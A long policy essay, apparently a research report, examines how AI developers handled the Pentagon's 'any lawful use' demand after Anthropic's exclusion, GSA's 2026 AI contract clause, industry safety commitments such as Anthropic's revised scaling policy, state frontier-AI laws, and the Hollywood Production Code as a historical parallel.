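Miami Herald's *Pentagon makes deals with AI companies to expand classified work*, a reprint of a *New York Times* report, reports that officials wanted every company to accept a single standard and disliked giving contractual guarantees. Yet people briefed on the talks said that at least some companies had obtained safeguards similar to those Anthropic wanted on drones and surveillance. Those safeguards may have been weaker than they sounded, or the Pentagon may have been willing to accept such limits as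 part of "any lawful use" but not as conditions set by a supplier. If the second explanation is right, a shared standard might win its members better wording, as long as they did not claim the final say over what it meant.

Replacing Claude took longer than signing agreements with its rivals. In May, intelligence analysts still depended on Claude, and the move to ChatGPT and Gemini, Google's model, had run into technical problems. Grok and ChatGPT joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified platform, on August 31 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). On September 10, Michael said that about 90 percent of classified work had moved away from Anthropic and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He added that military users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok much faster.

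Michael had good reason to present the switch as a success. Another official told the same reporter that with Claude at home he could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The official blamed the platform, which did not let him build agents or connect AI to his email, rather than the models. Even if Michael overstated the success, the Pentagon replaced its only classified model in about seven months, during a war with Iran. None of the three rivals appears to have tightened its terms since OpenAI's March amendment.

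### Who supported Anthropic, and in what

Some of the strongest support came from the rivals' own staff. Protect Democracy's *Safeguarding frontier AI labs’ guardrails from government overreach* (2026) describes a court brief that dozens of scientists and researchers at OpenAI and Google filed in March in their personal capacities. They opposed the designation and endorsed the two restrictions, arguing that the best current systems cannot safely carry out fully autonomous lethal targeting. They left open whether contracts, laws or something else should impose the limits.

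More than 560 Google employees signed an open letter urging their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified military work, according to The Next Web's *Google signs classified AI deal with the Pentagon*. They went further than Anthropic, which had only wanted to keep two limits while doing that work. The letter appeared on April 27, and Google signed its contract at 4 p.m. the same day.

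A Google director left in June over the company's military contracts, according to *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026). In October, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, resigned in protest, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). Staff protests helped produce Google's weapons pledge in 2018, but in 2026 they led to no visible change in the contract.

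The companies themselves were more careful. OpenAI told the government it should not designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. It also asked officials to offer OpenAI's terms to every AI developer and to try to resolve the dispute with Anthropic. But it made these requests while taking the contract that made Anthropic easier to replace. When Duffy wrote, soon after the designation, large military suppliers such as Boeing, Lockheed Martin and Palantir had said almost nothing in public.

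Four trade associations supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit in April. In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), they argued that the department had turned a disagreement over contract terms into a security finding, skipped the procedures Congress required, and probably violated the First Amendment. They also complained that contractors could not tell which products they had to rebuild. Many of the associations' members sell the government products made with Claude, so they risked losses of their own. None of the main arguments depends on Anthropic's two restrictions being right.

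A company that defends Anthropic's right to refuse the Pentagon's terms also protects itself against similar treatment, and it can keep selling to the Pentagon. That support may help in court or in Congress, but it doesn't make it harder for the Pentagon to replace Anthropic with a rival. That would require rivals to adopt Anthropic's restrictions and give up sales, which no leading rival did.

### The call to refuse together

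Just Security's commentary *Big Tech’s Moment of Truth on AI Safety*, published the week of the ultimatum, urged the leading developers to reject the Pentagon's demand collectively. One of its arguments was that so few companies make frontier models that together they have bargaining power none of them has alone.

By the time of its final version, xAI had already signed, so a complete refusal was no longer possible. A partial one might still have worked for a while. If OpenAI and Google had held out, the Pentagon would have had to replace Claude with Grok alone, and Michael later called relying on a single model a mistake. With a war beginning, officials might have preferred to accept two limits on uses they said they did not intend. But the developers' bargaining power would have shrunk as Grok improved and open models became good enough for more of the work. The best time to agree on a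 joint refusal was before the Pentagon had a signed alternative.

Commentators mainly argued that if a developer abandons its limits as soon as a powerful customer objects, people have little reason to believe its other safety promises. Some consumers reacted this way. ChatGPT uninstalls rose by nearly 300 percent in the days after OpenAI's deal, and Claude became the most popular app in the United States for a time, according to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*. The criticism may also have helped OpenAI obtain its March amendment, but the company kept the contract.

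OpenAI says its contract protects the red lines better than Anthropic's did. But according to the commentary, companies cannot verify a promise of lawful use, because what counts as lawful can depend on classified interpretations and companies lose sight of the model once it is in classified systems. OpenAI's cloud controls partly address this problem. xAI and Google have not disclosed a comparable way to check.

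### A joint veto over public policy

Antitrust law may bar competitors from agreeing to refuse the Pentagon's terms. Even if it doesn't, a joint refusal is more open than a single company's to the objection that nobody elected these companies to limit what the government does, because officials could no longer buy elsewhere. Trump raised this objection when he accused Anthropic of trying to make the Pentagon obey its "Terms of Service instead of our Constitution".

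Some of the Pentagon's critics share this worry. Duffy thinks the designation was an abuse of power, but she also writes that Congress, not a company's terms of service, should set the legal boundaries for AI in war. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects to private companies deciding matters of warfare that are the state's responsibility. Her objection applies to OpenAI's cloud controls as much as to Anthropic's contract terms.

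Defenders of a joint refusal can reply that a seller is free to decline terms, and that declining them does not stop Congress from authorising the disputed uses explicitly, paying for a government model, or requiring companies to supply one. They can add that Congress never chose "any lawful use". Hegseth imposed it by memorandum, and OpenAI negotiated its safeguards in hurried private talks without congressional oversight, as Rosen complains. On this view, a joint refusal would mostly overrule the executive branch, in an area where Congress has not decided.

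Congress rarely acts quickly, which weakens this reply. At the height of the dispute, four senior senators sent a letter asking both sides to keep negotiating. In late April Congress was still far from passing limits on military AI, according to Axios, though advocates had specific proposals. One advocacy group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, wanted a "five-second rule" to give the person approving an AI weapon's action a few seconds to think. If Congress cannot agree on such limits, it may also be unable to overrule companies that impose their own, so a joint refusal could last for years without anyone having voted for it.

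But the same deadlock keeps "any lawful use" in place. Without a joint refusal by developers, opponents of AI surveillance have to get a ban through Congress and past a possible presidential veto. A joint refusal would instead require the executive branch to persuade Congress to authorise the surveillance openly. Putting that burden on the executive is easier to defend for a use that threatens citizens' rights than for an ordinary military decision. The objection is therefore weakest against a refusal that covers a few published uses and ends once Congress legislates on them, and strongest against one that lets developers judge individual operations.

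## The federal purchasing clause, 2026: industry objects together

In the same spring that the Pentagon signed up Anthropic's rivals, the General Services Administration (GSA), the civilian government's main buyer, proposed its own "any lawful use" term. Companies objected, and GSA dropped it. The term was part of GSAR 552.239-7001, a standard clause for contracts that involve AI. GSA published drafts in March and June and issued the final text around October 1.

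### The March draft

GSA published the first draft on March 6, the week Hegseth formally excluded Anthropic. The draft was probably not a reaction to Anthropic's refusal, because GSA dates it to January, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). Hegseth's own memorandum also dates from January.

GSA's draft *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) would require a seller to give the government an irrevocable licence to use its AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" during the contract. The system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the "discretionary policies" of the seller or of the company behind the model. The clause would override any of the seller's policies or commercial agreements that conflicted with it ("this clause controls").

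The licence alone would have cancelled a usage policy. The ban on refusals would also have covered safeguards that operate while the model is in use, such as filters and standing instructions. But GSA added that it was not asking for "retraining of the model or alteration of model weights", so a restriction trained into the model would have survived. The draft therefore gave developers a reason to move their bans into training, and the D.C. Circuit later counted that kind of restriction against Anthropic.

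An agency and a seller could also agree to revise the licence terms for a single order. In theory, a developer could have used this to keep a ban on surveillance, but it would have needed each agency's consent, and it would have been negotiating from a contract in which it had already given up the ban.

GSA planned to put the clause into its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of standing contracts through which agencies buy commercial products. Sellers would have had 60 days to accept the clause or lose their place on the Schedule, according to the law firm Baker Botts.

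### What the sellers disliked

Wiley explained in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* that, under its existing rules, GSA usually takes only the rights that a seller's standard commercial licence gives any customer. The March draft reversed this for everyone who sold AI to the government or used it in work for the government, so it upset far more companies than the few that train frontier models.

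Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) list the main criticisms in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. Companies thought the clause covered too many contracts. They objected to the unlimited licence and to a flat ban on foreign AI components, even open-source ones. They also complained that GSA was making such a large change informally, through a contract update. Only the complaint about the licence involves use restrictions, and companies also had commercial reasons to dislike the licence.

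Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The tool uses a large developer's model, on terms the company can't negotiate. Under the March draft, the company would have been responsible for whether that model refused requests, and a false assurance to the government can lead to triple damages under the False Claims Act. Such a company has good reason to oppose a ban on refusals even if it has no opinion about autonomous weapons.

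The law firm also pointed out a contradiction. The draft required truthful answers, but developers often make a model refuse questions it cannot answer reliably.

GSA extended the comment period by two weeks, to April 3. Specialists expected the extension to change little. The law firm Bradley (2026) told contractors that month that "the clause survived" and advised them to prepare for it.

### The June draft

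On June 17 GSA published a rewritten clause in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The licence was now "strictly limited to the specific purposes and scope of work" in the contract or order, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It covered only the commercially available features that the work required. GSA also removed the ban on refusals.

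GSA also gave way on most of the other complaints. It replaced the ban on foreign components with a duty to "maximize" the use of American models, exempted AI built into common products such as word processors, and let sellers keep ownership of material they already had.

But the June draft kept the override of sellers' terms. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) quotes the draft as saying that its requirements "take precedence over conflicting provisions" in a contractor's policies and agreements. The override did much less harm to use restrictions than it would have in March, because the draft no longer included a general right to every lawful use, which a usage policy could conflict with. A developer's ban on mass surveillance would conflict with the June licence only if an agency placed an order for mass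 surveillance, and the two sides would then be bargaining over a single contract again.

One part of the clause became stricter between March and June. An executive order of July 2025 tells agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles", which require truthful answers and forbid slanting them toward an ideology. The March version of the clause required sellers to make "commercial efforts" to comply with these principles, and the June version required them to "ensure" compliance. Pullin and colleagues warned that this change mattered for models with built-in safety policies. An agency that could no longer object to a model simply for refusing a request might still object that the refusal was biased.

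### The August comments

GSA received more than 75 comments by its August 3 deadline. The comments whose contents are known barely address use restrictions, no doubt partly because GSA had already removed the terms that threatened those restrictions. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but pressed GSA on scope, data ownership, cost and the duties that contractors had to pass down to their suppliers.

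Much of the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's comment concerns intellectual property. The clause would give the government ownership of whatever the model produced under the contract, even if the output drew on the contractor's own material. For example, the government might own the answers a model produced from a contractor's private reference library.

The coalition also asked GSA to limit the override to terms about the security, integrity and confidentiality of government data. This would have been the most useful change for a developer with a usage policy to protect, but the coalition wanted it because contractors cannot make a model's developer change its terms and did not want to be liable when the developer refused.

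Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that the big technology companies concentrated on responsibility for other people's models. Palantir, which runs other companies' models on its platform, called it irrational to hold a platform to standards for models it did not control, and urged GSA to withdraw the rule completely. Nvidia had the opposite worry, that people who publish free models might be shut out of government work because nobody could get them to sign the required terms, even though they may never see any government data.

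Nvidia attached a July letter from more than 230 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir. The letter, by far the largest joint action in the episode, defended open-weight models. Use restrictions are harder to enforce on these models because a developer cannot monitor them or switch them off after release.

### The final text

GSA issued the final clause as a class deviation, a departure from its own regulations that it can apply before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause immediately, and it took effect on October 19. It covers purchases of AI and generally excludes tools that contractors use only internally.

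GSA kept its position on sellers' terms. When the clause applies, it overrides any conflicting policies, terms of service or click-through agreements, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

The June retreat on use rights and refusals appears to have held. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the changes in detail and mentions no return of the lawful-purpose licence or the ban on refusals. Civil liberties groups would also probably not have welcomed the text if either had come back. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that the "really scaled-back version will have significantly fewer harmful effects" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*).

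GSA also cut most of the language on unbiased AI. Sellers must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. But the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said could mean very different things to different people. Anex-Ries thought the wording left "a little bit of room" for an official to try to coerce a vendor.

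An agency may also suspend use of a model "at any time", whereas the June draft allowed this only until the seller had fixed a performance problem. An official who dislikes a refusal can therefore stop using the model and switch to another, as any customer could.

### Did the objections cause the retreat?

GSA says that industry's objections led to changes in the clause, at least in the June draft, and those changes closely match the March complaints. One definition in the final text resembles a test that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, proposed at a public session in July, so the agency evidently considered outside comments then too. GSA has some interest in looking responsive, but it probably would not have rewritten so much of the clause without the complaints.

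It is less clear that acting together made the difference. Baker Botts noted that federal law generally requires 60 days' public notice for procurement policies with significant outside effects, and GSA had initially allowed 14 days for comment. A single letter could have alerted GSA's lawyers to the conflict. They may also have noticed that on March 26, between the two drafts, Judge Lin suspended the president's order against Anthropic. And the administration wanted agencies to buy more commercial AI, which is difficult on terms that commercial sellers won't accept.

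The White House had already committed itself to rules on unbiased AI through an executive order. GSA tightened those rules in June despite objections and softened them only in the final version, and the order still applies. The lawful-purpose licence seems to have had no comparable order behind it, so GSA could drop it without contradicting anyone senior. At the Pentagon, by contrast, the secretary himself had imposed the "any lawful use" requirement.

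I think the objections caused the retreat, mostly because the draft threatened so many companies' ordinary business. Use restrictions benefited because the same clause contained provisions that a reseller or a chip maker would oppose for its own reasons. It is unclear whether GSA would have given way to a campaign about use restrictions alone.

### Commenting compared with refusing

A company that files a comment can still accept the clause and make the sale if the agency ignores it, whereas one that refuses a term in a negotiation may lose the contract to a rival. No company could win a contract from a rival by staying quiet while others filed comments with the GSA, because the clause would be the same for every seller. So companies lacked the usual incentive to defect from an industry code of refusing such terms.

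Commenting is also safer. GSA had asked for objections, so a critical company was not defying anyone, and a trade association could put the criticism in its own name. At the Pentagon, by contrast, Michael treated Anthropic's public criticism as part of the risk the company posed. Commenting also carries less antitrust risk, because American law generally allows competitors to petition the government together.

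The closest companies came to refusing was to warn, according to Will, that they might have to look for government work outside GSA. That would have hurt GSA, which wants agencies to buy through its contracts, but the companies would still have been selling to the government.

The companies' gains were also limited. The narrower clause lets developers keep any use restrictions they have in civilian contracts, but it does not require them to have any, and an agency can still ask for broader rights in a particular deal. The clause did not change the Pentagon's requirement. The Pentagon's May agreements came after the first round of comments had closed, and they included Google and OpenAI, which later signed the July letter defending open models. The same companies can object together to one agency's terms while accepting similar terms from another.

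On October 27, eight days after the clause took effect, GSA announced an expanded agreement that gives federal agencies a 40 percent discount on Claude, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*. The Pentagon was still excluding Anthropic at the time. Judge Lin's rulings had cleared the way for the GSA deal. GSA also had less at stake in Anthropic's restrictions than the Pentagon did, because most civilian agencies have no use for autonomous weapons. The restrictions on surveillance are more likely to cause conflict with civilian agencies, because police and immigration agencies could want uses that Anthropic forbids.

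GSA still has to put the clause through formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment. Developers could use the comment round to ask jointly for a provision they have not yet won, stating that a seller's published use restrictions still apply despite the override. None of them would have to turn down a contract to do so.

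## The shared frontier AI standards that exist now

Developers who wanted to defend their use restrictions together would have existing arrangements to build on. Most leading developers belong to the same industry body, have signed the same international safety commitments, and publish similar policies for managing the dangers of their models. These arrangements cover what a model might help a terrorist or hacker do and what it might do on its own, but they contain very little about what a government may do with a model it has bought.

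### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the forum. xAI, the first rival to accept the Pentagon's terms, was not among these six companies.

The Forum funds research, publishes technical reports and testifies to Congress. Its most concrete joint project is an information-sharing agreement that all its members signed in March 2025. The agreement lets them tell one another about flaws in models, likely attackers and "capabilities of concern". *FMF Information Sharing* gives biological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and model autonomy as examples of these. The sharing system was running by February 2026, according to the Forum's *Progress Update*.

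The agreement allows members to share information but does not require them to. Even so, the Forum spent about a year working out its scope with the members' experts and lawyers, according to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Rivals would probably need longer to agree on which sales to refuse, because that raises harder antitrust questions than sharing a warning about a security flaw does.

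None of the categories covers a customer's demand to drop a restriction. When Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, Anthropic could not use the agreement to check whether that was true.

### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and companies from Europe, the Middle East and Asia, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. xAI also signed, so the signatories included all four developers that later won the Pentagon's $200 million agreements. The British government added more names in February 2025, according to its page for the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

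Each company promised to publish a framework for measuring the risks of its models. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not mitigate, according to Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit*. But each company decides for itself how much risk is too much, and nobody can penalise one that breaks these promises.

An earlier agreement had already given reason to doubt such promises. At a summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

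Companies have done better at publishing safety frameworks than at keeping the promise to hold back dangerous models. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 companies besides Anthropic that have adopted a framework. In March 2026, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, wrote in its *AI Safety Newsletter #69* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all lacked robust commitments against releasing models they judged highly dangerous. If that is right, the Seoul commitments lost their substance in less than two years, and competition alone may have been enough to cause this.

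### The European code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still obey the Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

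The AI Act limits some government uses of AI. For example, it bans social scoring and restricts live facial recognition by police in public places. But it does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which leaves out the customers most likely to want autonomous weapons or secret surveillance. A developer that sells one model to both civilians and soldiers still has duties under the Act for the civilian product, but the Act does not cover the soldiers' use of it.

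### Why surveillance and weapons fall outside

OpenAI wrote its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both the European code and California's law on frontier AI, so it shows what a developer has to cover. It has four categories of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The severe harms it covers include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage.

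Mass surveillance fits none of these categories. It may harm millions of people without any deaths or single incident. Harmful manipulation comes closest, since it includes efforts to undermine democratic processes, but a government can watch its citizens without trying to manipulate them. OpenAI also describes its work on harmful manipulation as exploratory.

OpenAI defines loss of control as being unable to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. An autonomous weapon could easily kill more than 50 people, but it is still under control if it attacks the targets its commander wants. The category also includes autonomous conduct that would be murder if a person did it, which would not normally include lawful killing in war.

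Anthropic's main safety policy has the same gap. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) deals with catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to the company's usage policy, where the two bans in the Pentagon dispute came from. It does treat states as a possible danger in one passage, which recommends that once AI can greatly speed up AI research, developers show convincingly that their models would not make it much easier for anyone, even a team working for a leading state, to cause a catastrophe. But this is advice to the industry, and it would not stop a government from using a model to monitor its citizens' purchases and movements.

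The gap probably exists because governments hosted the Seoul summit and wrote the European law, and they wanted companies to prevent disasters. Companies could agree to that without offending an important customer. All of these texts commit companies to doing things governments wanted, while a ban on government surveillance would have committed them to refusing governments.

OpenAI's latest proposal for shared rules is also about capabilities. It calls for limits on how far future systems may exceed human abilities, according to ai-today.org's *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI did not specify the threshold or the test.

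On surveillance and weapons, developers came closest to common terms when OpenAI asked officials to offer its contract to every developer and Google talked of a consensus. Neither company proposed a rule that developers would keep even if the Pentagon rejected it.

### Clauses that refer to rivals

Published frameworks often depend on what competitors do. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism.

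OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and assess whether it would meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". These conditions make it harder for OpenAI to weaken its safeguards quietly, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them.

The clause may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026, after its Astra model neared a critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 version on September 1.

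Anthropic had a similar clause from the start and later broadened it. Williams and Freund trace it to a footnote in the 2023 policy that applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

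Until February 2026, Anthropic committed to demanding future safeguards that it could relax if rivals were careless. It now commits to more modest safeguards and promises to do more in certain situations. It will delay its own work as needed to meet a higher standard if it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model, or if all competitors with such models have strong protections. If a competitor introduces a better safeguard at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but does not promise to delay work to do so.

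The change matters most when Anthropic does not know what its rivals are doing. The old policy would have kept the stronger safeguards in place if Anthropic lacked evidence about them. Now Anthropic has to match its competitors only if it has "strong evidence" that every relevant one is careful, and it admits that it will often lack the information.

A developer could write either kind of clause for its use restrictions, but both would help a government that opposed the restrictions. If a developer promised to ban mass surveillance until a rival allowed it, officials would only need to sign up one rival, as they did with xAI. If the developer promised to add a ban once every competitor had one, a single holdout could prevent it indefinitely. These clauses don't require a formal agreement among competitors, but they let the least cautious company determine everyone's terms.

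### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

The same rewrite, version 3.0, took effect on February 24, 2026, and removed Anthropic's best-known safety promise. The original policy required stronger safeguards once a model could do something dangerous, such as help people make biological weapons, and Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not provide them.

Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including filters against chemical and biological weapons work. It moved some of the more demanding future measures, such as protecting models from theft by foreign states, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, saying it could not "commit to following them unilaterally".

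Its main reason was a collective action problem. The danger from AI depends on what all developers do. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful developers set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

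Anthropic (2026) also explained that its danger thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But slower, more thorough studies had not shown that the risk was high, so it had a weak case for asking other companies or governments to act. Federal interest in AI safety rules was also low, and some of the planned safeguards might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic quoted the research organisation RAND, which had called its highest security standard for AI models "currently not possible".

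Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he also supported it because he thought the old policy had started to distort Anthropic's judgement. People assessing a model are under pressure not to find that it has crossed a threshold if that finding would stop work, perhaps for years. He accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause, although the policy had always allowed revisions.

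Critics considered this a broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that some observers no longer gave any weight to AI companies' safety commitments, and asked why another developer should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep. The Center for AI Safety described a vicious circle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which leads companies to loosen their commitments further.

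Williams and Freund, writing for GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, were also critical at first. They argued that a pause would have shown the world that Anthropic took the danger seriously, while a report that called the risk unacceptable and then justified releasing the model would cause much less alarm. They worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse. But they came to prefer the change to leaving in place a promise that Anthropic probably would not have kept, and they valued the new risk reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months.

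Anthropic's defence answers the charge of dishonesty better than it answers the Center for AI Safety's objection, because a company can be open about why it will not stop alone and still add to the pressure on everyone else. Williams and Freund point out that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation. The company has since clarified that it remains free to pause, and the July 2026 version of the policy adds that it "would strongly consider" pausing even where its commitments do not require it.

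### The same argument applied to use restrictions

The new policy took effect on the day Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum, but the evidence suggests a coincidence. A source told CNN that the two events were unrelated (Duffy and Eadicicco, *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*). Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, and the scaling policy had never contained the two bans that Hegseth wanted removed.

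Anthropic's reasoning about pauses in its scaling policy could also be applied to those bans. If Claude refuses to help with mass surveillance and the Pentagon uses Grok instead, the surveillance goes ahead. Anthropic refused alone that same week, even though by that reasoning refusing alone achieves little.

There are two good reasons to treat a pause differently from the two bans. A pause is meant to lower the total risk, so it fails if others carry on, but a company can decline to take part in something it considers wrong even if somebody else will do it. The bans also put only one contract at risk at first, while a long pause could let rivals overtake the company.

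Hegseth's threat of a wider boycott removed much of that difference. State coercion can bring a fairly cheap restriction closer in cost to a pause, and Anthropic had just concluded that a company cannot promise to pause on its own.

### State laws

Three American states have made part of this voluntary system compulsory. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). Developers must also follow the frameworks they publish, and the legislation tracker BillTrack50 puts the maximum civil penalty at $1 million.

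New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to have safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois' SB 315 takes effect the same day and will add annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

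The laws make only some of a developer's promises binding. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to meet "baseline legal requirements" and keeps the Preparedness Framework for practices that go further. Anthropic likewise handles its legal duties in a separate compliance framework. Both companies can therefore revise their more ambitious promises without changing the document the law requires.

State law could help a developer resist a federal demand to drop a safeguard, if the safeguard is in the framework it must follow by law. The developer could tell an official that dropping it would be illegal. Its large rivals would also have to follow their own frameworks, although those might be weaker. California's law also requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it could not drop the safeguard in secret.

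That would be useful if a department wanted a model without its protections against biological weapons. It would have done little for Anthropic in February, because California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the Pentagon was asking for lawful use. A developer could still voluntarily add a ban on mass surveillance to its framework, but a court might decide that the ban was unrelated to catastrophic risk, and the developer could delete it later.

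Federal law also overrides conflicting state law. If the president used the Defense Production Act to compel a developer to supply a model, the act would protect the company from penalties for complying, so it could no longer cite a state fine as its reason for refusing. A state duty would not clearly prevent an exclusion like Anthropic's either. The D.C. Circuit looked at what a supplier does regardless of its motives, so its reasoning could also cover a developer that restricts its model to obey California law.

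The federal government may also act against the state laws. SB 53 allows for the possibility of federal standards, but the administration's AI Action Plan threatened action against states over their AI rules, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*. The Center for AI Safety noted reports that the White House had pressed Republican lawmakers in Utah to drop an AI safety bill. A developer that relied on state law to resist a federal department could give the federal government another reason to override that law.

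## The Hollywood Production Code, 1930–1968

Government control of American film came before the industry's own code, whereas state laws on frontier AI came after developers had written their own standards. Chicago passed the first film censorship ordinance in 1907, and by the 1920s seven states and many cities had boards that could cut or ban a film. The big studios then adopted a shared code, hoping that the boards would find less to cut and that the federal government would not intervene.

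The Production Code satisfied officials because they wanted restraint and the studios supplied it. But it also left the studios with one office that read nearly every script, which gave governments a convenient place to apply pressure.

### Why the studios wrote a code

Film companies first challenged censorship in court. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Mutual Film Corporation v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* (1915), a distributor argued that Ohio's film censorship law violated the free speech guarantee in the state's constitution. Under the law, a state board approved only films it considered moral, educational or harmlessly amusing. The Court upheld the law, calling the showing of films "a business pure and simple" and declining to treat films as part of the press.

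The D.C. Circuit reasoned similarly about Anthropic in 2026, treating the company's refusal as a decision about contract terms rather than an expression of opinion. Once judges class a company's conduct as commerce, the company has to look for protection outside free speech law.

Twenty-two state legislatures considered censorship bills in 1922, according to Digital History's *Film Censorship*. That year the studios founded a trade association, the Motion Picture Producers and Distributors of America, under Will Hays, a former postmaster general. According to Maltby's *The Production Code and the Hays Office*, more than 60 percent of the studios' domestic sales and almost all their foreign sales came from places with official censors.

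Maltby argues that the association worried even more about antitrust law. A few companies dominated both production and distribution, and independent cinema owners wanted the government to end this dominance. Hays preferred to argue about morals, because the studios could make concessions on the content of films with less risk to their business.

The association's 1927 list, known as the "Don'ts and Be Carefuls", collected what state and foreign censors already cut. It banned 11 subjects, including drug trafficking, ridicule of the clergy and sexual relationships between black and white people, and advised care with 25 more, but Hays's staff could only advise producers. Their best argument was that a studio wasted money by filming scenes the censors would remove.

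Sound made that argument stronger. Local censors could easily cut a silent film, but cutting a talking picture put the sound out of sync with the image. Producers therefore wanted firmer guidance before filming.

### From advice to enforcement

The 1930 Production Code added moral principles to the industry's existing list of restrictions. Daniel Lord, a Jesuit priest, drafted much of it, and its first principle was that no film should lower the moral standards of its audience. But studios did not at first have to submit their scripts, and a jury of their own production heads settled disputes.

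The association made script submission compulsory in 1931, and the Code reduced censors' cuts by 30 to 50 percent. But the Depression had reduced cinema audiences, and sexual content still sold tickets. In 1932 the film executive Joe Schenck told Hays that if the association enforced the Code strictly, producers would abandon it, even if every state then set up a censor.

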